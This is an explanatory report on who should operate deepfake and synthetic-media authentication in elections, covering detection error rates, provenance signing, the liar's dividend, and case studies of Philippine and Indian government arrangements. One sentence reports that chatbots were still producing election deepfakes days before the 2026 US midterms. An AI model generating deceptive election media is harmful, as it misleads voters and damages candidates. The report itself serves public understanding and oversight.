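# Who should operate AI content authentication during elections

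## What authenticating election media involves, and who could do it

Content authentication means establishing whether a piece of media is genuine, altered or synthetic. Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Plenty of misleading election material involves no AI, such as cheapfakes, which are real clips that someone has cut, slowed or falsely captioned. Election commissions, police laboratories, social media companies, newsrooms and charities have all taken on parts of authentication, and they disagree about who should be in charge.

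A hypothetical case shows what authentication involves. Mara Venn is running for governor of a province. On Thursday evening, three days before the vote, a 40-second audio clip begins circulating in messaging groups. In it, a voice much like Venn's tells an aide that the district hospital will close after the election. The background noise suggests a restaurant. By Friday morning, radio hosts are playing the clip. Venn says it is fake, while her opponent cites it as proof of her plans. Nobody knows who recorded it.

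Six jobs follow from this. The first is defining what counts, which should happen in the months before the campaign. A rule against deepfakes covers a cloned voice, but it might not cover a real recording with the word "not" cut out, or a comedian's impression of Venn. A legislature or an election commission can write the definition, or a company can write its own in its terms of use, without a parliamentary vote. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, for example, bars customers from using the company's products for scaled campaign messaging, including images and video, that argues for or against a candidate.

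Then someone has to examine the clip. They need to get a file as close to the original as possible (each forward through a messaging app may compress the sound again), run software on it, telephone the restaurant, and reach a verdict of genuine, altered, synthetic or undetermined. Announcing the verdict is a separate job, because a finding that a laboratory emails to the police on Friday doesn't help a voter who hears about it on Monday.

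Acting on the verdict may mean a takedown, in which a platform removes content by choice or on a legal demand. It may also mean labelling the clip, limiting its spread, prosecuting someone, or leaving the clip alone. If the platform removes the clip on Saturday and a waiter then comes forward with the phone that recorded it, the waiter needs somewhere to appeal and an answer before Sunday. Finally, somebody pays for the software licences and the night shift, and can withdraw that funding.

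An operator is anyone who does one or more of these jobs. Different operators can easily share them. For example, a police laboratory can examine Venn's clip while a newspaper announces the result and a platform decides how to respond. When one body does all six jobs, outsiders are poorly placed to catch its mistakes.

### What detection, provenance and human checking can show

Detection means inferring from the file itself, usually with software, whether it is synthetic. A developer trains a model to tell the difference, using recordings known to be genuine and others known to be synthetic. Audio tools often begin by turning the sound into a chart of the frequencies present at each moment. The model then learns patterns that speech generators leave behind, many of them too faint for a listener to notice. For Venn's clip it returns a score, say 0.83. Someone must choose the threshold above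 which a clip counts as synthetic. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also mislabels more genuine recordings.

A detector is trained on the generators that existed at the time, so a newer voice model may leave traces that the detector has not learned to recognize. Compression, restaurant noise or re-recording through a second phone can also remove the traces altogether. General-purpose chatbots are a poor substitute for detectors. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most of the chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had produced the material themselves.

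Even a perfect detector would establish only whether media is synthetic. In 2026 a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads mocking James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking outlet, describes one in which a lifelike Talarico proclaims that Jesus was a radical feminist while a woman hurries three children past him. National Republicans also ran a deepfake ad of Talarico, and according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, their Senate campaign committee defended it as the candidate's "own words". A detector could correctly mark both ads as synthetic without establishing whether the Citizens for Sanity ad is satire, whether the Republican ad quotes Talarico fairly, or whether either harms anybody.

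*The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026) sorts the uses of generative AI that came to public attention in the 2024 elections into seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. It treats the authenticity of the communicator and the correctness of the content as separate matters. Software that looks for traces of AI measures neither. A rule that targets "AI-generated content" therefore covers dissenting as well as impostering. It also misses cheapfakes, which pass a detector because the footage is real. PolitiFact found that many of the viral items it examined in the 2024 American campaign were cheapfakes.

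Provenance data is a record attached to a file that shows where the file came from and how it was edited. Content Credentials are signed provenance data that follow C2PA, an open standard maintained by a coalition of companies and media organisations. In outline, a camera or editing program computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one pixel or audio sample. The program bundles the hash with details such as the device, the time and the edits, and signs the bundle with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check the signature against the matching public key. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the file has not changed since it was signed. An editor who later crops the picture adds another signed record that points back to the earlier one.

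All this authenticates only the file, and only as far as one trusts the signer. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen playing a deepfake, and a properly signed picture can circulate under a false caption. The provenance record is also easy to lose, because screenshots omit it and some services strip it on upload. Missing provenance therefore does not show whether a file is genuine. If the waiter recorded Venn on an old phone, the genuine recording would have no credentials, and neither would a cloned voice. Leaked recordings will often lack credentials, because the people who make them have good reason not to sign. Provenance is most useful for material whose maker wants to be identified, such as an election commission's own announcements.

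Human checking covers everything a person does beyond running a tool. The Texas Tribune (2026) checked an ad that showed the Republican candidate Wesley Hunt in a polling place. It warned readers that detection tools make errors and pointed to blurred signs, an oddly folded American flag, slightly unnatural movements and an overly polished look. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, by the global civil society alliance CIVICUS, describes how the team at the Indian outlet BOOM combines reverse image searches, frame-by-frame analysis and the data stored in the file.

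Visual clues become harder to find as generators improve, and Venn's clip is audio only. A checker would instead try to establish whether Venn was in a restaurant that week, who the aide is, where the clip first surfaced, and whether its sentences appear in an old speech. These checks can settle a case, but they are slow, and a private conversation may have only two witnesses, both employed by Venn. CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, observed that more sophisticated disinformation in the 2025 elections was making debunking harder. An operator with three days and no original file may have to say "undetermined", even though that verdict is unpopular, because it is sometimes the only correct one.

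### The error arithmetic

If 100 of 10,000 clips are fake, a tool that is right 95% of the time on both fake and genuine clips would flag 95 of the fakes. (The 95% is a round number chosen for illustration.) It would also wrongly flag 5% of the 9,900 genuine clips, producing 495 false positives. Only 95 of its 590 flags, or about 16%, would be correct.

Let *p* be the share of clips that are fake, *s* the share of fakes the tool catches, and *f* the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When fakes are rare enough, (1 − *p*)*f* is much larger than *ps*, so most flags are wrong, even if the tool does well on a test set with equal numbers of fake and genuine clips.

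A larger share of the tool's flags are correct when people submit only clips already under suspicion. Suppose half of those clips are fake, so that 100 fakes arrive with 100 genuine clips. The tool still flags 95 fakes but only 5 genuine clips, so 95% of its flags are correct. The table varies only the number of genuine clips checked alongside the 100 fakes.

| Genuine clips alongside 100 fakes | Fakes flagged | Genuine clips flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Share of cleared clips that are fake |
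|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | 95 | 495 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1,900 | 95 | 95 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 5% |

A platform that scans every upload is in the top row, or in a worse position than that row shows. If it removed whatever the tool flagged, it would take down about five genuine clips for every fake. For 95% of its flags to be correct, the tool would have to wrongly flag only about one genuine clip in 2,000. A hotline or police laboratory that receives suspicious clips is nearer the bottom, so the same software can be reasonable for it to use and reckless for a platform.

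Requiring a second tool to agree would raise the 16% to about 78% if the two tools made their errors independently. The actual gain will probably be smaller, because noise and compression that confuse one tool are likely to confuse the other.

In the bottom row, 5% of cleared clips are fake, so a clean result from a hotline is much weaker evidence that a clip is genuine than one from a platform. The half-and-half mix also depends on who submits clips. A campaign that wanted to bury embarrassing but genuine recordings could send in a thousand of them and expect the tool to flag about fifty as synthetic. Someone has to review each flag before it becomes a verdict, so the hotline still has to pay for human checking.

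### The liar's dividend

Venn's clip may equally be real, in which case the danger is her false denial rather than a convincing fake. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. It grows as the public learns about deepfakes, because each warning about cloned voices makes "that wasn't me" a little easier to believe.

During the 2024 American campaign, PolitiFact reported that Donald Trump had falsely claimed that a montage of his gaffes, released by a group of his opponents, was AI-generated. Trump also said that a real crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters was AI-generated. People who believed this pointed out that Harris's plane showed no reflection of the crowd, but the Atlantic Council (2024), a Washington think tank, explained that the plane was angled away from the people. It also noted that the crowd story was not quite the usual liar's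 dividend, since Trump was denying evidence of an opponent's popularity rather than of his own misconduct.

Journalists at the scene settled the Harris case with their own photographs. No detector could have settled it as well, because a good fake may show no trace of AI, and a voter who wants to believe Trump can always say so. Confirming that media is real requires a witness, a second recording or a signed original.

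An operator needs to confirm genuine recordings as well as expose fakes. If it publishes only debunkings, voters cannot tell a clip it has checked and found genuine from one it has never examined, and Venn can keep denying a real recording. A false positive, in which the operator labels a genuine recording fake, does even more harm because it gives the denial official support. Incentives also favour debunking, since exposing a fake usually pleases the candidate it targeted, while confirming a genuine recording hurts the person in it, who may be the minister in charge of the laboratory.

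### How often it happens

The broadest count of incidents involving generative AI in elections is *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland. It lists 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, and 80% of those countries had at least one. Candidates and parties produced 25% of the incidents, and foreign actors produced 20%. The source of 46% is unknown.

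IPIE (2025) built its database from media reports, so the total of 215 incidents counts only what journalists noticed. It includes every reported political use of generative AI, such as voter targeting. CIVICUS overstates the matter by calling all 215 incidents deepfake disinformation, even though its own breakdown counts 38% of the incidents from national parties and candidates as beneficial. India and the United States lead with 30 incidents each, and thinner press coverage may explain some of the low numbers elsewhere.

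Even so, 215 is a small number for a year in which nearly half the world's population could vote. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that fears about AI went beyond the evidence, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more than AI. They draw on persuasion research, including an analysis of 40 field experiments in the United States, which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections. If whole campaigns barely change votes, one fake clip probably won't either.

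That argument is strong for national results but weaker for a case like Venn's, where a fabricated confession appears on the last weekend of a provincial race, because such an event is not much like ordinary campaign contact. *Brave New Ballot*, from IFES, a non-profit that supports election authorities, acknowledges that some experts found limited effects in 2024 but argues that this is no reason to relax, citing first the volume and pervasiveness of synthetic content.

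The volume has grown since. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI by May 2026. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) raised the number to at least 164 by early September. Greenwood (2026) reported 220 by mid-October, only 27% of them with a disclaimer, in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. The project had found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle. After the midterms, Deck (2026) gave the final figure in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The project counts all AI-made or AI-enhanced ads, deceptive or not, so its numbers cannot be used to extend IPIE's series.

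A University of Girona study of incidents from 2023 to 2026 offers a wider but vaguer finding. According to Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries*, the director of the study's research group said that almost half of all countries saw malicious uses of AI in 2024. The director added that the study did not try to establish whether any election result changed.

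### Four arrangements and four tests

Operators differ in who controls them. In a state-run arrangement, a public authority is in control, as under Singapore's law on online falsehoods, which lets the authorities order corrections or takedowns. In a platform-run arrangement, the company that hosts the content is in control. Neither the state nor a platform controls an independent operator, such as a newsroom or a university laboratory.

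In a multistakeholder arrangement, several kinds of organization share control. Cooperation alone doesn't qualify. Before South Africa's 2024 election, CIVICUS reports, the electoral commission set up reporting channels with Meta, Google and TikTok and worked with fact-checkers, but a reporting channel doesn't give outsiders a vote on what the company does. Asking who can overrule whom helps show whether control is shared. The arrangement can also vary by task within a country, with the state setting definitions, a charity examining the media and a platform acting on the findings.

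Four tests help in comparing them. The first is capture, which is open or hidden control of an operator by a party with a stake in its verdicts, such as a government, a company or a funder. IPIE found that candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents, and some of them are in government or soon will be, so capture is a practical worry. If Venn's opponent is the sitting governor and appoints the head of the laboratory, a correct verdict of "genuine" will still look politically influenced. Charities face similar pressure from their donors. Neutral rules do not remove the suspicion of bias either. Republican advertisers paid for 81% of the AI ads in Greenwood's October tally, so an operator that treated every AI ad alike would still have ruled mostly against one party.

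Misuse against lawful speech is the risk that an operator applies its powers to satire, criticism or genuine reporting. *The AI Election Panic* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) warns policymakers against outright bans on political deepfakes because of this risk and because the impact of AI content had been limited. The risk depends heavily on who acts. Others can dispute a fact-checker's mistaken verdict, but the same mistake in a removal order silences someone until after the vote.

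Accountability means that people can find out what an operator did and get it changed. It includes published methods and error rates, reasons for each verdict, and appeals that are decided before polling day. Platforms have done poorly on this. According to CIVICUS, only Meta released any detail after the 2024 elections on how well its measures had worked, and it released little.

Observed effectiveness is what an operator has achieved in real elections, rather than what its rules or software vendor promise. Its effects on votes mostly can't be measured, since even IPIE says that the impact of generative AI on a particular election is difficult to measure. It is easier to measure how many clips an operator examined, how many hours each verdict took, how often it was wrong, and whether people who heard a clip on Friday had heard the verdict by Sunday.

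## The Philippines: government agencies with a purchased detector

On 12 May 2025 Filipinos elected half their Senate, the whole House of Representatives and more than 18,000 local officials. Government bodies took on most of the authentication work. The Commission on Elections (COMELEC), the constitutional body that runs elections, wrote the rules and asked platforms to remove posts. The Cybercrime Investigation and Coordinating Center (CICC), an agency under the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), bought a deepfake detector from a company in Singapore. Officials also announced a National Deepfake Task Force led by the Presidential Communications Office (PCO), which speaks for President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.

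Marcos had already been a target. Biometric Update's *Philippines election authority deploys deepfake task force, digital IDs for overseas voters* describes an April 2024 audio clip in which a voice like Marcos's seemed to order military action against China, and a later video that falsely tied him to illegal drugs. The election also took place during a feud between Marcos and the family of his predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte. Two months before the vote, the authorities arrested Duterte and sent him to The Hague to face allegations of crimes against humanity. Any ruling on whether a clip of either man was authentic could therefore help one side in the election.

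### COMELEC's rules and the objections to them

COMELEC created an anti-fake-news task force in 2023 and relaunched it in 2024 as Task Force KKK sa Halalan. KKK stands for the Filipino words for truth, honesty and justice. The task force got its powers from COMELEC's *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (Resolution 11064), which the commissioners adopted in September 2024.

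The resolution separately defines deepfakes, cheapfakes and "softfakes". Softfakes are subtle and often imperceptible edits that influence opinion, a category broad enough to include a retouched campaign portrait. Editing is an offence only when someone uses it to spread false information in a campaign or about the election, but COMELEC's definition of misinformation covers people who did not intend to mislead.

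COMELEC allowed AI in campaigns but required candidates to disclose it, either in lettering as large as the largest on the poster or aloud at the start and end of a recording. They also had to explain how much they had manipulated the material, confirm that everyone depicted had consented, and attach a watermark or provenance data.

When the task force finds a suspicious clip or receives a report of one, it preserves the evidence and carries out an "initial validation". It then orders the suspect to explain why COMELEC should not file a complaint, and sends the platform a removal request that names the rule broken and is signed by an official. The resolution sets no standard of proof for the validation and gives people whose posts are removed no way to ask for them back. The task force must publish debunkings of false claims about the voting system or COMELEC itself, but it doesn't have to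 announce its findings about clips of candidates.

Lawyers had worried about this before the resolution existed. COMELEC's chairman, George Garcia, first proposed banning AI from the campaign. *COMELEC urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content* (Galaura, 2024) reports that the Legal Network for Truthful Elections (LENTE), a group of election lawyers, replied in June 2024 that content regulation elsewhere had led to "censorship and abuse", and that it preferred disclosure. LENTE objected to the state judging content but not to the state monitoring the campaign. Its director, Ona Caritos, urged COMELEC to build a systematic social media monitoring unit with help from fact-checkers. Oliver Xavier Reyes, a law lecturer at the University of the Philippines, argued for regulating the platforms instead, since this would not restrict anyone's speech. COMELEC's resolution included both the disclosure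 LENTE wanted and the ban on false content it had warned about.

The registration requirement drew the sharpest public objection. The original text required anyone running an account mainly to promote or defeat a candidate to register it, with a notarised affidavit and a copy of an identity card. COMELEC could ask platforms to block such accounts if they were not registered. On 30 October 2024 the Makabayan bloc, a group of left-wing legislators, wrote to COMELEC that the rules were "overbroad". The bloc raised privacy concerns and feared that a loose definition of disinformation would lead to takedowns and blocked accounts.

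Within weeks, COMELEC ended the registration requirement for private supporters through Resolution 11064-A (*Comelec drops social media registration rule*, 2024). *Poll watchdogs laud Comelec's update on social media regulations* reports that election watchdogs welcomed the change on privacy grounds. The amended rules kept the AI disclosures and the list of prohibited acts, and both appear in *COMELEC Social Media Rules*, a guide by the Philippine law firm NDV Law.

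COMELEC's legal basis for acting remained weak. It treated misuse of AI as an election offence under a section of the 1985 election code written to punish people who spread false and alarming reports to disrupt voting or confuse voters. The European Union Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2025) said that COMELEC's interventions had at times amounted to "de facto law-making" and that some were open to legal challenge.

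### The Ensign detector

In February 2025 a CICC analyst described the tool to a House hearing, according to Manila Bulletin's *DICT tells House panel*. The user installs the program, turns it on and plays the suspicious video. The program takes snapshots and, within 30 seconds, puts a red X in the lower right corner of the screen if it classifies the video as a deepfake. The analyst also showed fake clips of Tom Cruise and Mark Zuckerberg beside the originals. Such famous clips can illustrate the problem, but they don't measure how often the software errs.

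The purchase details came out on 20 March. Manila Bulletin's *Gov't launches anti-deepfake task force, AI tool* reports that the government evaluated four products, chose one from the Singapore firm Ensign InfoSecurity, and paid 2 million pesos (about €32,000) for 500 licences, or 4,000 pesos each. There is no public record of what the other three products were or how the four compared. The CICC's director, Alexander Ramos, said the agency would share the tool with accredited partners, including universities, fact-checkers and two citizens' election watchdogs, Namfrel and the Parish Pastoral Council for Responsible Voting.

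Three weeks later, with the election a month away, the tool had still not reached them. Claire Castro, a PCO undersecretary, said in an interview that the office was "just waiting" for the app (Flores, 2025, *Anti-deepfake, scam detector app coming*). No public record shows which partners eventually received a licence, or whether any did before the vote.

The claim of 95% accuracy came from Ramos in Rosales (2025), *DICT Procures Digital Tool vs Poll Deep Fakes*, and no published test supports it. *A Real-time Deepfake Detection Solution for Enterprises, Governments and End Consumers*, from the manufacturer, Ensign InfoSecurity, advertises a lower figure of "up to 90%" and also cites no test. That figure is a best case, so the average could be much lower. Ramos also said the software could judge photos, but Ensign lists only audio and video.

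The Ensign product that fits the officials' description is Aletheia, launched in September 2024. Techgoondu's *Ensign unveils AI tool that detects deepfakes in real time* (2024) explains that engineers trained it on fakes they made with open-source tools. Aletheia works best for checking identities live, as when an employee suspects that the executive on a video call is an impostor, although it can also check people in YouTube videos. Political clips on Facebook differ from these uses because they are often compressed several times and made with unknown generators.

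A useful test would have used Philippine clips, with speech in Tagalog and Cebuano, in the condition in which voters receive them. It would have reported missed fakes and false positives separately, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each occurs. Where fakes are rare, even a detector that is truly 95% accurate can be wrong about most of the clips it flags. As officials described it, the screen shows either a red X or no X, so it can't display an undetermined result. A volunteer at a community meeting may therefore take a missing X as proof that the clip is real.

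The CICC's estimate of how many deepfakes were circulating is no firmer. At a conference on 11 and 12 March, the agency reported detecting 200 to 300 a day, according to *Deepfakes, cyber attacks seen to rise as 2025 elections approaches* (2025). Eight days later, *CICC will intensify fight against fake news and deepfakes* (2025) put the number of reports the agency had received over the preceding few weeks at roughly 200. An agency can detect clips that nobody has reported, but three weeks at the daily rate would come to between 4,200 and 6,300 deepfakes. The CICC did not explain what it had scanned, which software it had used, or who had confirmed the results. Manila Bulletin describes the 200 reports as covering deepfake scams and misleading content, so even the smaller number combines fraud with political content and may include material made without AI.

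### Removals, and the missing verdicts

COMELEC, DICT and the CICC used a commercial "social listening" platform, rather than the detector, to find false content. They used it to spot viral misinformation, detect threats and gauge public sentiment, according to Arizona State University's *Country Profile*, which the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA based mainly on interviews with COMELEC's experts. The task force formally opened its Threat Monitoring Center on 9 May, three days before the vote, according to ABS-CBN's *Halalan Threat Monitoring Center to fight 'fake news'* (2025). The *Country Profile* credits the monitoring with significantly reducing the spread of harmful narratives but gives no figures.

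The numbers that do exist come mostly from the EU Election Observation Mission's *Philippines 2025 Final Report* (2025), and they concern removals and fact-checks.

| Activity around the May 2025 vote | Published figure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| COMELEC removal requests to Meta | 1,326, with 94% approved within 24 hours | How many concerned deepfakes, and how many were mistaken |
| TikTok removals, 7 to 12 May | 4,100 posts that broke its policies | How many followed a COMELEC request |
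| Election posts reviewed by the fact-checkers VERA Files and Rappler | 57 | How many were synthetic |
| Clips run through the Ensign detector | None | Whether anyone used it on election material |
| Verdicts from the National Deepfake Task Force | None | Whether it issued any |
| Posts restored after a complaint | None | Whether anyone could complain |

Meta's approval rate means that Meta removed, or at least decided against, about 1,250 posts within a day. That is fast, and the mission's social media analyst praised it in Chi (2025), *Disinformation had ‘limited impact’ on polls*. But the rate measures how often Meta agreed with COMELEC, and Meta had reasons to agree. DICT credited its own pressure on the company for removals in as little as one hour, according to GMA News' *DICT reports faster takedown of election disinformation on Meta platforms*. An hour leaves little time to judge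 whether a post in Cebuano is a joke. DICT's secretary, Henry Aguda, had complained of slow responses, but he conceded that moderators without local knowledge of humour, sarcasm and dialect might remove legitimate posts, Newsbytes.PH reported.

The observers concluded that disinformation had a limited impact, partly because of COMELEC's tough stance and its work with 24 organisations, including civil society groups and technology companies. They also credited extra paid work by fact-checkers and a new Meta model for detecting rule violations. They found less disinformation than they had expected, and if there was little to begin with, the removals may have contributed only modestly to limiting its impact.

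The low volume could partly reflect material that went undetected. Platform staff told the observers that coordinated troll operations were getting harder to trace. A submission to Meta's Oversight Board (2025) reports that in 2022 false posts ran on pages with fewer than 1,000 followers, where fact-checkers did not see them, and that the same tactics returned in 2025.

### Who judged clips about the president

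In mid-March the CICC was planning a task force with members from government, technology companies, the media, schools and civil society. It might have qualified as multistakeholder, depending on which members could overrule the others. On 20 March Ramos announced that the PCO would lead the task force, supported by the CICC, DICT and the National Bureau of Investigation (NBI), according to GMA News' *PCO partners with CICC in combating fake news, deepfakes*.

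The PCO's job is to present the president favourably. The Presidential Communications Office's *PCO inks MOA with CICC to fight fake news* reports that its secretary, Jaybee Ruiz, said when he signed the agreement with the CICC that fake news had grown stronger in the weeks since Duterte's arrest. Less than two months before the election, he linked the campaign against fakes to the event that most divided the president's supporters from his opponents.

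It is unclear whether the task force ever met. Manila Bulletin wrote that the government had formed it, while *PCO, CICC launch hotline 1326 vs scams, deepfakes* (2025) reported that it "would also be formed". Without a published verdict, nobody can show whether the PCO skewed any in the president's favour, which is a serious fault in an arrangement that depends on public trust.

Ramos told a press briefing that accredited partners would run the software and reach their own findings, and that the government would not dictate the results, according to Manila Bulletin. That would guard against capture if a partner could publish a finding the government disliked and keep its licence. But the government had chosen the software and decided whom to accredit, and partners would have had no independent way to check a red X. Fact-checkers with other detectors and their own reporters could have resisted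 pressure more easily than parish volunteers.

The officials' stronger argument was about speed and capacity. Ramos compared a deepfake to a fire that someone must catch before it grows, and noted that suspicious links often vanish soon after platforms flag them, so investigators have to look quickly. A town council candidate has no direct contact at Meta and no forensic staff, whereas a national agency can monitor around the clock and send platforms one signed request. The quick removals in May perhaps support having a fast channel to the platforms and a shared laboratory, but COMELEC and the CICC could have run both without the president's press office.

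COMELEC had a conflict of interest too, since its rules prohibited false information about COMELEC itself. The EU Election Observation Mission found that it tended to answer doubts about the process dismissively or punitively. When a municipal candidate raised the possible hacking of vote-counting machines, COMELEC filed a cyber-libel complaint against him, an offence that carries up to eight years in prison. After the election, it suspended his proclamation as a winner. The case involved no deepfake, but COMELEC would also have "validated" any clip that alleged fraud in the count.

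Ruiz told a House hearing that Meta had rejected the PCO's request to delete a fabricated memorandum, and he cited the case as grounds for regulating social media (Cruz, 2025, *Media groups, advocates oppose planned regulation vs disinformation*). If he was right that the memorandum was fabricated, Meta left a forgery online. The refusal also meant that the president's office could not get content removed just by asking.

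### Fact-checkers alongside the state

VERA Files, Rappler and Agence France-Presse rate posts for Meta in the Philippines under a programme that requires certification from an international fact-checking network. VERA Files and Rappler reviewed 57 election posts, 46 on national matters and 11 on local ones. COMELEC sent Meta about 23 times as many removal requests. The two totals are not directly comparable, because one fact-check can cover many copies of a post. Even so, the 57 reviews could explain only a small part of the removals, and there is no public account of what was false in the rest.

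Fact-checkers show more of their work. VERA Files' *Video, photos of protesters calling for Escudero's resignation are AI-generated* drew on India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which helps fact-checkers examine suspicious media, to assess a clip of protesters demanding Senator Francis Escudero's resignation. The unit's reviewers pointed out that two men's faces changed shape within seconds. A commercial detector, Hive, gave one frame a 98% score, and two other image classifiers also indicated AI generation. Readers could check the faces themselves, which a removal request does not allow.

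A later case shows why it matters who announces a verdict. In February 2026, just after a House committee dismissed two impeachment complaints against Marcos, a video appeared to show him saying he had "a lot of dogs in Congress". VERA Files' *Video of Marcos saying he has ‘a lot of dogs in Congress’* (2026) found that the maker had manipulated a recycled news graphic, and reported a Hive score of 98.5%. Because the verdict helped the president, it is easier to believe from a newsroom than it would have been from his communications office.

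Independence has limits here as well. Hive's scores are as hard for an outsider to audit as Ensign's, although VERA Files published them alongside other evidence. The group has trained PCO staff to counter misinformation and also works for Meta, which confirmed in 2025 that it ultimately meant to replace fact-checking partners with user-written notes worldwide. In *Transparency, access to information better than regulation*, the National Union of Journalists of the Philippines opposed letting the bureaucracy decide what is fake and wanted platforms to support outside fact-checkers. That would leave the checkers dependent on the companies' continued interest.

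### The arrangement after the vote

By 2026 the PCO had taken the lead from COMELEC. On 4 March it launched Oplan Kontra Fake News, a campaign against false information that brought in major newspapers, and it later set up an Anti-Fake News Desk where the public could report posts. On 13 April the PCO, DICT and the Department of Justice signed an agreement that covers deepfakes. According to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT, PCO, DOJ formalize ‘Oplan Kontra Fake News’ amid rising deepfake threats* (2026), DICT supplies the technology, the PCO handles public messaging and the Justice department prosecutes. The agreement contains safeguards for journalism and dissent, but it is unclear how they would work in practice.

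Posts about the president's health were among the first targets. The desk flagged them and the PCO sent evidence to the Justice department, according to Proud Bisaya Bai's *Government widens crackdown on fake news vs Marcos* (2026). By May the authorities had arrested a former broadcaster in a cyber-libel case over allegedly fabricated medical records of Marcos, according to Chua's *More moves to regulate online disinformation* (2026). The office that speaks for the president was choosing which claims about his health to send to prosecutors who also answer to him. That is a problem even though forged medical records would be harmful and every flagged post may have been false. In a statement on the arrest of an online content creator, the country's Commission on Human Rights warned that government sanctions based on whether a claim is true may amount to unconstitutional prior restraint.

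In a letter of 10 April, DICT and the PCO also "required" Meta to act against fake news that they said threatened public order (GMA News, *Gov’t 'requires' Meta to crack down on fake news*, 2026). Congress was considering bills that would let authorities order removals and punish refusal, but none was in force by June. In May the NBI was still asking legislators for a clear legal basis to go after AI-generated deception (Escosio, *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*, 2026).

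Resolution 11064 applied only to the 2025 national and local elections and to the parliamentary vote in the Muslim-majority Bangsamoro region. Election authorities in the Maldives and Bangladesh have turned to it as a model, according to the Arizona State University profile. In February 2026, COMELEC began planning standards for buying AI tools and keeping people in charge of them. There is no public record of the Ensign detector being used or evaluated since the spring of 2025. Neither the detector nor the National Deepfake Task Force appears in Newsbytes.PH's coverage of the 2026 agreement or in Biometric Update's *Philippines launches broad crackdown on deepfakes as AI drives identity fraud surge*.

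The next nationwide test should have come on 2 November 2026, when voters were due to choose village (barangay) and youth councils. The vote did not take place because Marcos had signed a law that lengthened the officials' terms from four years to five and moved the election to 2028. *Comelec warns public against fake news on 2026 BSKE* (Damicog, 2026) reports that opponents petitioned the Supreme Court, which had not halted the law by late October. That month, a Facebook post claimed that the election would go ahead and that candidates could start filing on 26 October. COMELEC publicly corrected the post and needed no detector to do so, because it sets the filing dates.

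## India: the government's fact-check unit, removal orders and labelling rules

The Philippine task force published no verdicts, so its critics had little to challenge in court, but in India a dispute over whether a government may rule on claims about itself reached the courts. On 6 April 2023 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) amended the IT Rules, which set out what online platforms must do to keep their safe harbour. Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union's appeal on IT Rules 2023* explains that the amendment required platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that a government fact-check unit had identified as "fake, false or misleading".

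A platform that left up a post the unit had marked would have risked losing its protection from lawsuits and prosecution over that post, so the unit would not have needed to order a removal. The amendment wasn't written for deepfakes and didn't require the unit to examine any file. It would still have covered much election material, because the business of the central government includes most of what an opposition party campaigns on, from fuel prices to army recruitment. Both a genuine leaked recording of a minister discussing a subsidy cut and a cloned voice saying the same thing would have fallen within the unit's remit.

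Kunal Kamra, a political comedian, challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court, as did the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines. The government promised not to set up the unit while the case was pending and renewed that promise 11 times, according to an order of the Supreme Court of India (2024). On 31 January 2024, the two judges hearing the case disagreed on every point. The government then designated the fact-checkers of its Press Information Bureau as the unit on 20 March, a month before voting began in the general election. The Supreme Court suspended that decision the next day. After a third judge broke the tie, the High Court struck down the amendment on 26 September in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024).

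### The reasoning in the Kamra case

Article 19(2) of India's constitution lists the grounds on which the state may restrict speech. They include public order, defamation and incitement to an offence, but not falsehood. The government argued in effect that citizens have a right to accurate information, which the state may protect. According to Gupta's (2024) summary in *Judgment Matrix*, Justice A.S. Chandurkar, who broke the tie, replied that enforcing a "right to truth" went beyond what Article 19(2) permits.

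The amendment also failed to define "fake", "false" or "misleading". Justice G.S. Patel, who had voted to strike it down in January, wrote that "Anything could be said to be 'fake'" and called "misleading" entirely subjective. Other parts of the rule apply only to people who spread misinformation "knowingly and intentionally", a phrase that would have protected honest mistakes and probably most satire. Chandurkar concluded that the phrase did not apply to the part about government business.

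Both judges also objected that the government would judge claims about its own conduct, while companies, state governments and opposition parties had no such unit to defend them. They held that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equality. Bar & Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment* lists this objection first, describing the government as the final judge of "fake news" about itself.

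The rule applied to platforms but would also have affected users, because a platform loses almost nothing by deleting one person's post but could be sued for keeping it. Patel called platforms a "vulnerable segment" for this reason and expected them to remove material whose legality was merely uncertain. Chandurkar agreed that the rule would have a chilling effect. He also found it disproportionate and beyond the powers the Information Technology Act gave the ministry. The government had offered to limit how it would use the rule, but Chandurkar held that neither this concession nor a narrower reading could make the rule valid.

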